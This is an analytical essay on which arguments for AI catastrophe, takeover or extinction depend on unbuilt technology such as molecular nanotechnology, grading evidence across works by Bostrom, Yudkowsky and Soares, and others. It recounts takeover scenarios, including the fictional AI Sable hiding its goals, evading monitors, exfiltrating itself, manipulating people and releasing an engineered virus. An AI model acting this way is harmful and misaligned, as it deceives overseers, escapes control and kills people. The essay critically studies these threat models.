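# Which AI catastrophe arguments depend on unproven physical engineering

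## What does it mean for an argument to depend on a technology?

Philosophers, computer scientists and AI companies have published many arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill a large part of humanity or take control away from it. In most of these arguments, someone builds a very capable AI system, the system or its owner comes to have harmful aims, and something in the physical world then does the damage. They differ widely over what does the damage. Some depend on machines that nobody has built, such as molecular nanotechnology (tiny machines that would assemble objects atom by atom) or swarms of solar collectors around the Sun. Others depend only on the missiles, laboratories, factories and governments of today. An objection from physics or engineering can defeat an argument of the first sort without affecting one of the second, so it matters which sort a given argument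 is, though this is often hard to tell.

### Threat models and outcomes

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how AI could lead to a catastrophe. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Bales (2025) compares threat modelling to NASA's preparation for a space mission, in which engineers study failures that are plausible enough to deserve attention, without having to show that any of them will happen. Some threat models include arguments for their assumptions about the future, while conditional ones describe what would follow if certain claims were true.

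Many threat models feature a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all thinking tasks. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, uses a similar definition and adds some capacity to act in the physical world. Nielsen also grants that such a system would still be subject to physics, chemistry, biology and economics, which makes engineering evidence relevant to the debate. Some threat models need only a weaker AI. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, argues that an AI with a few crucial capabilities, such as hacking, persuasion or biological warfare, could be dangerous even if it were mediocre at everything else.

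Catastrophe, takeover and extinction are different outcomes, though authors often conflate them. A catastrophe is mass death or the collapse of civilisation; Sotala puts the threshold at ten million deaths. A takeover leaves AI systems with decisive power over humanity, whether or not anyone dies. Extinction is the death of every human.

Catastrophe, takeover and extinction require different physical means. A nuclear war would be a catastrophe, and Sotala points out that whoever commands a nuclear arsenal could start one without superhuman intelligence. A takeover could happen through existing institutions. In one of Sotala's scenarios, a company follows its AI adviser's strategy until nobody is strong enough to stop the company. Extinction requires much more, because the means must reach people on remote islands and in bunkers as well as in cities. To survive afterwards, the AI would also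 have to keep its power stations and chip factories running without people.

We can only guess how likely an AI takeover is to cause human extinction. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt supposes that misaligned AIs (AIs whose behaviour goes badly against their developers' intentions) have seized effectively all power. Greenblatt guesses that about half of the people alive would die in expectation, with about a 25% chance that everyone would. About 15 of those 25 percentage points come from the AIs' industrial growth after the takeover, which might boil the oceans, and only about 5 from killing during the takeover itself. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects a sharper split, with either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, partly because humans would fight back. Neither has data, and Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort. But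 both think people could survive a takeover, so an argument for extinction has to show more than that AIs would take over.

Authors use similar terms for different AI catastrophes, which can hide differences in the technology their arguments depend on. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as ways for humanity not to survive, but not a loss of political control alone. Bales follows a wider usage of "existential catastrophe" that includes a permanent dictatorship. Nielsen uses "xrisk" as shorthand for anything that kills hundreds of millions of people or more. Two authors who quote a probability of doom may therefore have quite different events in mind.

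### Three roles and four grades of evidence

A technology can be *necessary* to an argument, *replaceable*, or *outcome only*. Suppose a burglar plans to cut open a steel safe with a torch, drive away in a van, and retire to a yacht. The torch is necessary if nothing else will open the safe. The van is replaceable because a car would do. The yacht is outcome only because he gets it after the theft, which doesn't depend on it.

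The same technology can play different roles in different arguments. Greenblatt's ocean-boiling industry is outcome only in an argument that AIs will take over, because the AIs have already taken over by the time they build it. In an argument that everyone will die, the industry is replaceable, because it is one of several possible causes of death.

Four grades are enough to describe the evidence for a technology, which is a separate matter from whether an argument depends on it. A technology is *in use* if it works at scale, as container ships do. It is *shown in part* if someone has demonstrated pieces of it or a laboratory version. Fusion power belongs here because physicists have got more energy out of a fuel pellet than their lasers put into it, but no fusion plant feeds a grid. *Physics only* means that known physics allows the technology but nobody has built it, as with a crewed ship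 to another star. *Unspecified* means that the author does not describe the technology, as when a minister promises that "new technology" will deal with the waste.

Leaving the technology unspecified is defensible. A superintelligence would by definition be better at inventing things than the people writing about it, so its best weapon may be one that no human can name in advance. Nielsen makes roughly this point, borrowing the novelist Vernor Vinge's image of an "opaque wall across the future". But an engineer then has nothing to check, and the argument depends entirely on claims about how capable the AI would be.

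An argument is most vulnerable when it depends on a necessary technology whose only support is that physics allows it. A necessary technology that is already in use adds little doubt, and an outcome-only technology can be pure fantasy without weakening the argument.

### The removal test

We can test which role a technology plays by removing it from the threat model, along with every step that works only because of it. The technology is outcome only if the conclusion still follows as strongly as before, replaceable if it follows with lower probability, and necessary if it no longer follows.

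Safety engineers have long used a formal version of this, the fault tree. The unwanted event sits at the top, and below it branch the events and conditions that could bring it about, which the engineer joins with logic gates. Under an AND gate every condition has to hold. Under an OR gate any one of them will do. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for AI. Near its top stand six conditions under AND gates:

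- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible;
- someone builds an AI that can start the process;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it.

This path to catastrophe requires all six conditions, none of which is a weapon or a factory. In the model, a superintelligence that escapes containment automatically gains the means of world domination, so this level of the tree does not specify the physical technology.

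Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI bent on killing people has two independent routes. Nanotechnology has a 10% chance of working, and the other route has a 30% chance. Both fail with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the chance that at least one works is 37%. Without nanotechnology, the chance falls to 30%. If nanotechnology were the only route, removing it would lower the chance from 10% to zero. Proof that nanotechnology could not work would therefore refute the argument that has only that route, but only slightly weaken the argument that has two.

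These are the chances that a physical route works, which is only one factor in the chance of catastrophe. If there is a 50% chance that anyone builds an AI both able and inclined to try, then 37% and 30% become 18.5% and 15%.

An argument can lose little or almost all of its probability when a "replaceable" technology is removed. If nanotechnology has a 50% chance and the alternative has 2%, removing nanotechnology lowers the total from 51% to 2%, so the argument depends almost entirely on nanotechnology even though an alternative exists. A defender who says that the AI would find some other way therefore needs to name that way, grade the evidence for it and estimate its probability. Otherwise the reply only replaces a physics-only technology with an unspecified one.

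Sotala favors arguments of the form "A or B or C". A single detailed story about an AI takeover can fairly be criticized for piling up details that each make it less likely, and a set of alternative paths is harder to refute. But each path still requires several steps, and if four steps each have an even chance, the chance that all four happen is about 6%. Listing many paths helps only if some of them are individually strong or a great many can fail separately.

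### Routes that share a precondition

The 37% figure depends on the routes being independent, and real routes seldom are. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training*, a risk assessment course, gives the standard example of two valves on backup lines that share a design, manufacturer and operating environment. Whatever breaks one valve is likely to break the other, so both fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

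Routes to catastrophe can share a cause in the same way. Suppose nanotechnology and the other route both require a laboratory that will make what the AI orders without asking questions, and the AI has a 50% chance of finding one. If it does, nanotechnology has a 20% chance of working and the other route has a 60% chance. Otherwise, neither works. Their overall chances are still 10% and 30%, but the chance that at least one works is now half of 1 − 0.8 × 0.4, which is 34%. The table compares this with some other cases.

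| How the routes relate | Some route works | After deleting nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 30% |
| Both need the same laboratory | 34% | 30% |
| Nanotechnology works only where the other route does too | 30% | 30% |
| The two never both work | 40% | 30% |
| Nanotechnology is the only route | 10% | 0% |

If the two routes have probabilities of 10% and 30%, removing nanotechnology lowers the argument's overall probability by zero to ten percentage points. Removing the laboratory lowers it from 34% to zero, because both routes require one. This shared requirement is easy to overlook because it is much less interesting than the nanotechnology.

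*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that several independent risks together make a catastrophe more likely, but allows that some risks may be anti-correlated. For example, learning that a takeover by misaligned AI is unrealistic might make deliberate misuse of AI more probable. Correlation also matters for defences. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether AI safety techniques tend to fail under the same conditions, and recommends that researchers favour techniques whose failures are only weakly correlated with those of the leading ones.

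Cappelen and colleagues account for dependence between steps by estimating each one on the assumption that the earlier ones have gone badly. In their model, humanity survives if any of four things happens: scientific obstacles halt AI progress, governments ban the research, the AIs have tolerable goals, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of holding once the previous ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. At 10% each it is about 66%, and at 90% each it is one in ten thousand. Because differences at each step multiply, these last two estimates differ by a factor of more than six thousand, which is a good reason to treat any single overall figure with caution.

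### Possible, buildable, and buildable soon in secret

"Physics allows it" is a weaker claim than "engineers could build it", which is weaker than "an AI could build it soon, without anyone noticing". The atomic bomb illustrates the difference between the first two. After physicists reported nuclear fission in early 1939, a bomb looked physically possible, but whether anyone could build one stayed in doubt for years. Nielsen recounts that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, told President Truman that "the bomb will never go off". Leahy was wrong, so expert doubt is not a safe reason to dismiss a claim about engineering. But building the bomb took until July 1945 and the labour of more than 100,000 people, at sites that a government kept secret, and an AI working against governments would not have that help.

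Luuk (2026) formalizes the gap between the second claim and the third in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. Luuk describes a fast catastrophe as a chain in which a superintelligent agent exists, has or quickly acquires the knowledge it needs, quickly turns that knowledge into control, and quickly misuses that control. "Fast" means from minutes to a couple of weeks. The agent could complete the chain by getting past a thin barrier to something dangerous that already exists, by working entirely in the digital world, or by inventing new physical technology. Luuk argues that inventing new physical technology cannot be fast, because physical trials take months or years however intelligent the agent is.

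Luuk's simulations give every test a fixed duration regardless of the agent's intelligence, so they show what follows if testing is slow but cannot establish that it must be. The conclusion is also only about speed. An AI that could work undisturbed for ten years would not need a fast route, and the argument would then depend mainly on secrecy rather than speed.

### The AI is an assumption too

An argument that requires no new physical technology can still assume an AI that does not exist. Shah's *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment* splits a threat model into a development model, which explains how people build the powerful AI, and a risk model, which explains how that AI causes a catastrophe. The removal test applies to the physical technologies in the risk model and leaves the development model unchanged.

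An argument can assume a much larger advance in AI than in physical engineering. Nielsen assumes superintelligence but discusses an engineered virus, which is close to present biology. Cappelen and colleagues describe a threat that doesn't need superintelligence, in which millions of AIs of roughly human ability run large parts of the economy and the weapons systems. This is still a claim about the future, as Bales says of worries about AI catastrophe in general. If an argument still works after the exotic engineering is removed, that engineering is not its weak point, but people can still dispute whether anyone will build the AI it describes and whether that AI would behave as described.

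### A review of 81 papers

*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews peer-reviewed work on existential risk from AI and examines how carefully it states its physical assumptions. On 27 September 2024, the reviewers searched two large academic indexes, Scopus and Web of Science, and found 233 items. Removing duplicates left 188. They cut these to 110 after reading the abstracts, and to 81 after reading the full texts. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper and recorded on a common coding sheet how it defined AI and risk, how it treated time and probability, and which material, economic and institutional conditions it discussed.

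They found a fragmented literature with bold and often unsubstantiated claims. Many papers calculated probabilities or dates for events that nobody knows how to model, and many shifted from present AI to a vaguely defined general intelligence. Almost no paper discussed material conditions. One exception was a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that resource limits and the laws of physics must eventually constrain improvements in AI.

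The review acknowledges that its two indexes miss part of the field, and that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. It reports its findings as judgements, such as "almost no contribution", without counting how many papers made each mistake. It mostly considers the material conditions for building AI, such as chips, data centres and investment, and gives much less attention to those for carrying out a catastrophe once the AI exists. Its conclusion that these futures are closer to speculation than to plausible trajectories goes further than its evidence, because a claim can be plausible even if a paper fails to support it. The review does establish that authors seldom write down the physical assumptions behind their arguments, so readers usually have to reconstruct them.

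## Which arguments invoke nanotechnology, and do they need it?

In arguments about AI takeover, "nanotechnology" usually means the atom-by-atom assembly machines that the engineer Eric Drexler described in *Nanosystems* (1992). They would form chemical bonds by mechanically pushing reactive molecules into chosen positions, a process called mechanosynthesis. Their parts would mostly be diamondoid, a stiff material with a dense network of strong carbon bonds, like diamond. Some writers also use the word for engineered proteins and cells. These are much closer to existing biology, so an argument that needs only them is harder to attack on engineering grounds.

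### Bostrom's covert strike

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave nanotechnology a prominent part in *Superintelligence* (2014). The takeover argument in that book has roughly five premises:

1. An AI that can improve itself becomes superintelligent before it has any rival of similar ability.
2. Its goals conflict with human survival or control, and it hides this.
3. It gains influence over the physical world by hacking, persuading people or buying services.
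4. It develops technology that gives it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world.
5. It kills people deliberately, or destroys their habitat while building what it wants.

Nanotechnology appears in the last two. In Bostrom's example, the AI secretly spreads self-replicating devices around the world, too thinly for anyone to detect. At a set time they multiply into tiny factories, which release nerve gas or mosquito-like robots everywhere at once. In a variant, the AI is secure enough to ignore people, and its nanotech factories cover the Earth with solar panels, reactors and computers within days or weeks.

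Bostrom presents these as illustrations and warns against fixating on the details. *Superintelligence* also describes routes that don't use nanotechnology, in which the AI captures political processes, manipulates financial markets or hacks existing weapons. Bostrom's main reservation is that these routes may be "unnecessarily slow". The argument for takeover therefore doesn't need nanotechnology, which is necessary only to the claim that construction could cover the planet in days.

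Bostrom also considers an AI that excels at engineering but lacks other skills, such as persuasion. Such an AI could be decisive only if excelling in one field were enough to produce an overwhelmingly superior general-purpose technology. Bostrom's example of such a field is molecular engineering. Without nanotechnology, the AI would need another such field. Bostrom also doubts that an AI could manage real engineering projects without wider abilities.

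Bostrom claims that a concrete scenario sets a lower bound on how quickly and efficiently a superintelligence could act. This part of the argument is weaker, because a scenario sets such a bound only if it would work, and describing it doesn't show that it would.

### From ordered proteins to diamondoid bacteria

Bostrom borrowed one scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky (2008) had described it in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. A later version appears in his *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone.

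The general premise is that a sufficiently capable mind with a reasonable channel to the outside world would easily gain overpowering abilities that did not depend on human infrastructure. Yudkowsky usually uses nanotechnology as an example of how this could happen. The table lists the steps and grades the evidence for each.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The AI gets online and orders proteins from commercial laboratories | In use |
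| It has designed those proteins to do particular jobs | Shown in part |
| A person whom it has bribed or persuaded mixes them | In use |
| The mixture forms a first-stage nanofactory, which builds better machines | Physics only |
| The result is "diamondoid bacteria", which copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air | Physics only |
| The copies spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment | Physics only |

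Yudkowsky recalls that critics used to attack the second step by asking how even a superintelligence could work out protein folding. AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has largely ended that objection. But designing proteins that assemble themselves into a programmable factory is much harder than predicting a protein's shape. In the version that Bostrom retells, the first nanosystem takes its instructions as sound from a loudspeaker attached to the beaker, and nobody has made anything like that.

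If any step is impossible, this chain fails, but the general premise does not, because the AI might become independent another way. Yudkowsky calls the chain a lower bound on what a powerful intelligence could do, a claim open to the same objection as Bostrom's.

*AGI Ruin* also uses nanotechnology as a measure of ability. Yudkowsky counts an AI as dangerously capable if it could build a nanosystem, hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself, or manipulate people as though they were machinery. Nanotechnology is the standard example of a task that an AI could not learn through a million low-stakes failures. To succeed, an AI would have to carry over skills from easier tasks, and its good behaviour would have to carry over too. Neither point depends on nanotechnology, since many other dangerous tasks allow little practice.

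Yudkowsky's idea of a "pivotal act" depends more on nanotechnology. A pivotal act is a single large action by which the first group with a safe AI prevents everyone else from building an unsafe one. The usual example is using nanomachines to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI. If such machines are impossible, a pivotal act would be harder to carry out, but it would also be less urgent, because a hostile AI couldn't use them either.

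### Speed, secrecy and independence

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter explains why nanotechnology looked so useful for an AI. He imagined a mind running a million times faster than a human one, for which a week would feel like more than 19,000 years. Human factories and couriers would be intolerably slow for such a mind, so it would first seek "rapid infrastructure", a way of acting on the world at closer to its own speed. Molecular machines seemed to fit because their basic operations are quick and because they could copy themselves from atoms, which are precise, ready-made parts available everywhere.

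Nanotechnology also appealed in these arguments because an AI could prepare it in secret. Satellites can spot an arms factory, but an AI with a self-copying device wouldn't need to stockpile weapons. Bostrom points out that a single such device would be enough to start with, and that the AI's preparations might require only one pliable human helper.

The machines would also end the AI's dependence on people. A nanofactory that ran on sunlight and air could serve as the weapon and replace the workers who keep today's computers running.

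Other means offer only some of these advantages. A pandemic could be fast and secret, but it would kill the workforce that keeps the AI running. Robot factories could eventually make the AI independent, but people would see them being built. Political influence works through existing institutions, usually slowly. Only nanotechnology would let an AI skip the period in which people could still notice what it was doing and switch it off. Anyone who argues that an AI could cause a catastrophe without nanotechnology has to explain how it would get through that period, whether by deceiving people, bargaining with them or having their help.

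### Why a pandemic is not a full substitute

If the aim is only to kill people, an engineered virus seems a simpler weapon than a swarm of diamond machines. A commenter on *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, a forum post about the chemistry in Yudkowsky's public statements, proposed using pandemics as the example instead. The commenter suggested that ten pandemics a month would convey the danger without going far beyond existing biology.

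One reply rejected the idea on the grounds that a superintelligence "needs its own manufacturing infrastructure" before it makes sense to kill the people who keep its computers on. The writer was evidently Yudkowsky, since the replies use the first person to defend the statements that the post criticises.

According to this remark, a pandemic could kill people but not replace their labor, so the AI would still need something to mine, build and repair on its behalf. This is a good point that authors often miss when they substitute a virus for nanotechnology. But it applies only to an AI that needs working computers after the attack. An AI could release a virus without owning a factory if it did not care about its own survival, miscalculated, or was carrying out the wishes of a suicidal cult.

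The remark does not depend on diamondoid machines either. Yudkowsky's example of suitable manufacturing is repurposed algae, which already copy themselves using sunlight. The AI would have to make them build enough computing hardware to run on, and no one has made algae do anything like that. But the self-copying half of the technology exists in nature, so proof that diamondoid machines could not work would not refute this version of the argument.

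Other participants suggested ways around the problem. One proposed combining the pandemic with a medicine that only holds the disease off, so that a small, chosen workforce would have to maintain the AI's hardware in return for doses. Another thought existing robots might be enough, because most of the economy serves human needs, such as food and housing, that an AI does not have. Someone, apparently Yudkowsky again, wrote in later replies that a moderately intelligent system could not restart the economy with today's robots but that a superintelligence probably could. If that is right, even Yudkowsky's account does not strictly require nanotechnology, but without it the argument requires a more intelligent AI to control the robots.

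Yudkowsky also kept nanotechnology in the story because he thought talk of pandemics makes people imagine film plots in which the humans win. This reason is about persuasion and doesn't affect what an AI could build. The commenter with the medicine scenario had found that people took it more seriously than nanotechnology, but had tried it on fewer than ten people.

### The Sable story

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that companies will build a superintelligence if nobody stops them, and that with anything like current methods, it will acquire goals its makers did not intend. In their account, the best way to achieve those goals will leave no room for people, and the superintelligence will win the resulting conflict, killing everyone. Physical technology matters mainly to the claim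 that the AI would win.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss nanotechnology at length only in their book's online supplement, on the page *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*. They point to algae as proof that microscopic, solar-powered, self-copying factories are possible, and to ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins, as proof that a tiny machine can follow instructions to make a huge range of products. They argue that evolution has come nowhere near the physical limits because it can only accumulate small changes that are each useful at the time, whereas an engineer can change several parts at once. On their account, a superintelligence could therefore use ribosomes to make better tools, then use those tools to build machines from stronger materials. Their best guess is that it would succeed, because they see the task as mostly a matter of thinking and expect testing to cause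 little delay.

They then add that the guess "isn't critical" to the book. They write that humanity would lose even without such technology, and they deliberately wrote a takeover story in which the AI lacks a general ability to place atoms where it likes.

In *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander summarises the story of an AI called Sable, which becomes much more capable during a test, evades its monitors and steals a copy of itself. It pays for computers with hacked cryptocurrency and recruits people online, including some who think it is their boyfriend. It does not simply exterminate humanity, because the power would fail and its data centres would stop. This is the manufacturing problem again, and the rest of the plot describes how Sable gets round it.

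Sable releases a virus that feels like a mild cold but gives the average victim twelve kinds of cancer about a month later. SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that every GPU in the world is soon running a version of Sable to design individual cures for patients. After six months, a tenth of humanity has died. The labour shortage ends resistance to automation, and factories begin making humanoid robots. With so much computing power, Sable becomes fully superintelligent. According to Alexander, it stops needing people once it has enough robot workers or nanotechnology.

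Some reviewers nevertheless got the impression that the story relies on nanotechnology. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, lists "microscopic self-replicating factories that manipulate atoms" among Sable's inventions. Collier (2025), in *More Was Possible*, quotes a passage about tiny molecular machines as strong as diamond. Both accounts are compatible with the supplement if the machines arrive after the takeover is effectively decided. In Kraus's outline, they come after the pandemic and Sable's final self-improvement. Without these machines, Sable would still have to build or control a good deal.

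| What Sable uses | What it is for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen money, rented computers and human helpers | Running copies that nobody monitors | In use |
| A virus that quickly causes many cancers | Killing workers and making the survivors depend on AI | Physics only |
| A separate cure for each patient | Gaining control of the world's GPUs | Shown in part |
| Factories full of humanoid robots | Replacing human labour | Shown in part |
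| Molecular machines | Replacing human labour faster | Physics only |

The supplement's claim therefore holds for takeover, where nanotechnology is only an outcome. Extinction could happen without nanotechnology, but it would then require a robot workforce that can run mines, power stations and chip factories unaided, which nobody has built either. The mass deaths in the first six months depend only on the virus.

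That virus is no more proven than a nanofactory. Some natural viruses cause cancer, usually after years, but none does what Sable's does. So the story's takeover avoids one unproven technology but relies on another. But the virus is replaceable too, since its main purpose in the plot is to make people hand over computers and jobs to AI, which they might do without a plague.

Alexander makes a similar complaint. He finds the hacking, the plague and the AI boyfriends unnecessarily dramatic, since investors would compete to build automated factories for an AI that seemed useful. He prefers scenarios in which companies gradually give AI control of the economy because doing so is profitable. Those scenarios make the case for takeover less dependent on exotic engineering. He objects more strongly to the sudden leap in Sable's intelligence, which he considers an unjustified assumption about AI,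 and removing nanotechnology doesn't address that objection.

Kraus doubts that Sable would overcome so many obstacles. Better security at the company could have stopped the theft, and better security at biological laboratories could have stopped the plague. In the story, intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI of causing a pandemic that lasts for years. By the time a superintelligence appeared, billions of other capable AI agents might exist, and some might help people resist it. These objections are stronger against a slow takeover than against a nanotechnological one, because a slow takeover gives people more chances to notice and respond.

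Yudkowsky and Soares answer this in the supplement. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario from the plausible ones. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, they argue that an AI that found DNA laboratories closed to it would use another channel, such as founding a cult or buying robots to build a secret laboratory. But a secret laboratory would still need equipment, supplies and time, and people could discover it.

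Collier thinks the whole argument depends on a fast takeoff, a sudden jump from AI weaker than people to AI far stronger than people. Yudkowsky has replied that it does not. Collier seems to me at least half right about the physical side. An AI without nanotechnology could still win, but near-certainty that it would is hard to defend if people have years to react.

### Technology that nobody can name

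A more general argument underlies the Sable story, and Yudkowsky and Soares use it when a reader doubts a particular machine. They argue that present technology is far below the limits set by physics, and that a superintelligence would be much better than people at finding the technologies in between. People cannot say in advance what it would find, just as a scientist in 1850 could not have listed the inventions of the following century. So the most likely result, according to the supplement, is that it finds something at least as powerful as nanotechnology and humanity loses.

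The evidence for this technology is deliberately unspecified. The book supports the argument with a comparison to the Aztecs meeting Spanish guns. An Aztec who had never heard of gunpowder could not have named the weapon, but would have been wrong to conclude that no such weapon existed. Kraus quotes a similar comparison to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army.

Both comparisons show that people can lose to a weapon they never imagined. They are less useful for judging whether an AI could produce one, because the Spaniards arrived with guns that Europeans had spent generations developing, and a modern army relies on two centuries of industrial development. A superintelligence would have to invent its weapons and manufacture them inside the society it was fighting. A closer comparison would be a few modern engineers who land in 1825 without tools and have to build a tank before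 the cavalry finds them. They would probably lose, even though they know tanks are possible. The AI would have advantages they lack, including much faster thought and access to modern factories, so the outcome depends on how much of the work thinking can replace.

The conquest of Mexico also depended heavily on more than guns. Hernán Cortés had tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, and smallpox had ravaged the Aztec capital before it fell. An AI that won in a similar way would need persuasion and disease more than a secret invention.

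A common defence of the argument is that a beginner who plays a grandmaster at chess can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move. That is true if both start with the same pieces, but skill may not be enough if the grandmaster has only a king and a pawn. In a conflict with AI, people would start with nearly all the world's factories, weapons and power stations, and nobody knows how large a material advantage a superintelligence could overcome.

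Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that engineers need only one design to succeed, however many fail. They add that history suggests there is often some way to achieve a feat that physics permits. Their example is an artificial blood cell that would carry far more oxygen than a natural one. The reasoning is persuasive for a goal that definite, but less so for "defeat humanity soon, starting from some rented computers", since nobody has shown that physics permits that feat. The many possible designs may also fail together if they all require the same scarce materials or the same months of testing.

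The more confident someone is that AI will cause a catastrophe, the more likely they must think it is that routes other than nanotechnology would work. Alexander puts MIRI's probability that AI will wipe out humanity at around 95–99%, and the chance that a hostile superintelligence would win must be at least as high. Suppose that the chance of winning is 95%, and that nanotechnology and the other routes succeed or fail independently. Someone who gives nanotechnology a 50% chance then has to give the other routes a combined chance of 90%. Someone who gives nanotechnology a 10% chance has to give them more than 94%. Nanotechnology is not critical to such a view, but only because the person holding it thinks other routes, many of them unnamed, are almost certain to work. A person who thinks the overall risk is 10% can give those routes a much lower chance.

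The risks to prepare for in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* include bioweapons, drone swarms, nanotechnology, and technologies that nobody has concretely anticipated. Including the last category requires only the more modest assumption that unknown weapons are possible, which is hard to deny.

The best evidence for the argument would be an AI that repeatedly produced working physical devices that experts had thought decades away, after few trials and with ordinary equipment. Success in pure thought would be weaker evidence. In Kraus's account of the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. That would make it more believable that AI can find what people have missed, but a computer can check a proof, whereas someone has to build and test a machine.

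The argument would look much weaker if AI systems stayed far ahead of human scientists in theory for years while new materials, drugs and machines still arrived at the pace of laboratory work, or if detailed studies ruled out one proposed shortcut after another. Neither would refute it, because a defender could always reply that an even more intelligent AI would do better. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) raise this kind of objection to Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. A defender could answer the objection by stating in advance how capable an AI would have to be and what it should have invented by the time it is that capable.

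## Can machines build objects atom by atom?

Every scenario with nanofactories needs a machine that can put chosen atoms in chosen places, quickly and with very few mistakes. Drexler described such a machine in *Nanosystems*, and scientists argued about it for decades with very few experiments to draw on. In 2025 and 2026, a Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies, carried out some of the basic operations. Its results resolve part of that argument, and the failure rates it measured can be used to estimate roughly how far the technique is from building a machine.

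### Drexler's factory

Drexler's goal is atomically precise manufacturing, making useful objects with every atom in a chosen place. In a popular book, *Engines of Creation* (1986), he imagined molecular assemblers, tiny machines that would use mechanosynthesis to build almost anything, including copies of themselves. *Nanosystems* is more technical and proposes something closer to an ordinary factory, in which the smallest machines handle single molecules.

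In this factory, conveyors carry reactive molecules to positioning devices, which press each molecule against a growing part at the spot where a bond should form. Larger devices join the small parts into bigger ones, until the product is big enough to hold. Computers control every movement. Molecules in a chemist's flask collide at random, whereas Drexler's machines would bring together only those that were supposed to react, which should prevent most unwanted reactions.

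The machines have to be stiff because heat makes atoms vibrate. If a positioning arm behaves like a spring of stiffness *s* at absolute temperature *T*, its tip strays from its target by a typical distance of √(*kT*/*s*), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre at room temperature, that distance is about 0.02 nanometres, or roughly an eighth of the length of a carbon–carbon bond. An arm with a hundredth of that stiffness would stray ten times as far, which is more than the distance between neighbouring atoms, so it could easily hit the wrong atom. The need for stiffness is the main reason for building the machinery from diamondoid.

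According to a brief review by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Drexler expected each device to carry out more than a million operations a second and a factory to assemble a one-kilogram object in less than 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each operation added two atoms, the factory would need about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ devices working at once. Nobody could make that many one at a time, so the plan depends on factories that build more factories. Drexler also expected a production system to double itself in less than 10,000 seconds. At that pace, one device could become 2.5 × 10¹⁵ in about 51 doublings, or six days.

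By 2003 Drexler was stressing that his factories would contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". He told Open Philanthropy that he was less certain about the mobile assemblers in his first book than about the factories. Arguments about AI often fail to distinguish between the factories and mobile assemblers. Yudkowsky's "diamondoid bacteria" are mobile replicators, so they might not work even if everything in *Nanosystems* is correct, and an AI with a nanofactory would still have to design them.

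### Fingers and water

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon. In 2001 Smalley wrote in *Scientific American* that "self-replicating, mechanical nanobots are simply not possible in our world". He gave two reasons. To add one atom, a machine would have to control the many atoms around it that take part in the reaction, which would require many tiny fingers, and fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, since an atom bonded to a finger firmly enough to be carried might not come off at the end. Freitas and Merkle point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that these are objections to mechanosynthesis, not self-replication, so if Smalley was right, a nanofactory that never copied itself would be impossible too.

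*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between the two men. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed fingers that grip individual atoms. Enzymes and ribosomes position molecules without gripping every atom, because the atoms in a reacting molecule are already bonded to their neighbours and stay with them. His proposed machine would control only where the molecule went and which way it faced. If the reaction gave the wrong product, a designer would change the position, the molecule or the target.

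Smalley answered that enzymes work only in water, so an assembler that used them could not make anything that water would spoil. He thought this ruled out silicon crystals, steel and most other materials of modern technology. An assembler that worked without water, he argued, would need a kind of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries". Drexler replied that his proposed factories would contain no enzymes. He said that chemists already made metals, semiconductors and diamond without them, and that fixed groups of atoms beside the reaction site could take the place of a solvent.

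The argument about water was weak. In a 2004 letter in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he had heard of scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusions but of none who would endorse this reason for them. Smalley made a better objection in his last letter. A reaction depends on how all the atoms involved move, and a robot arm controls only a few of those movements. An arm that pushed two molecules together would usually cause some reaction, but seldom the intended one. Smalley doubted that the reactions that worked reliably would ever amount to more than "a very, very short list". Theory alone could not settle this, so someone had to try the reactions and count how many worked.

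### Reviewers without a verdict

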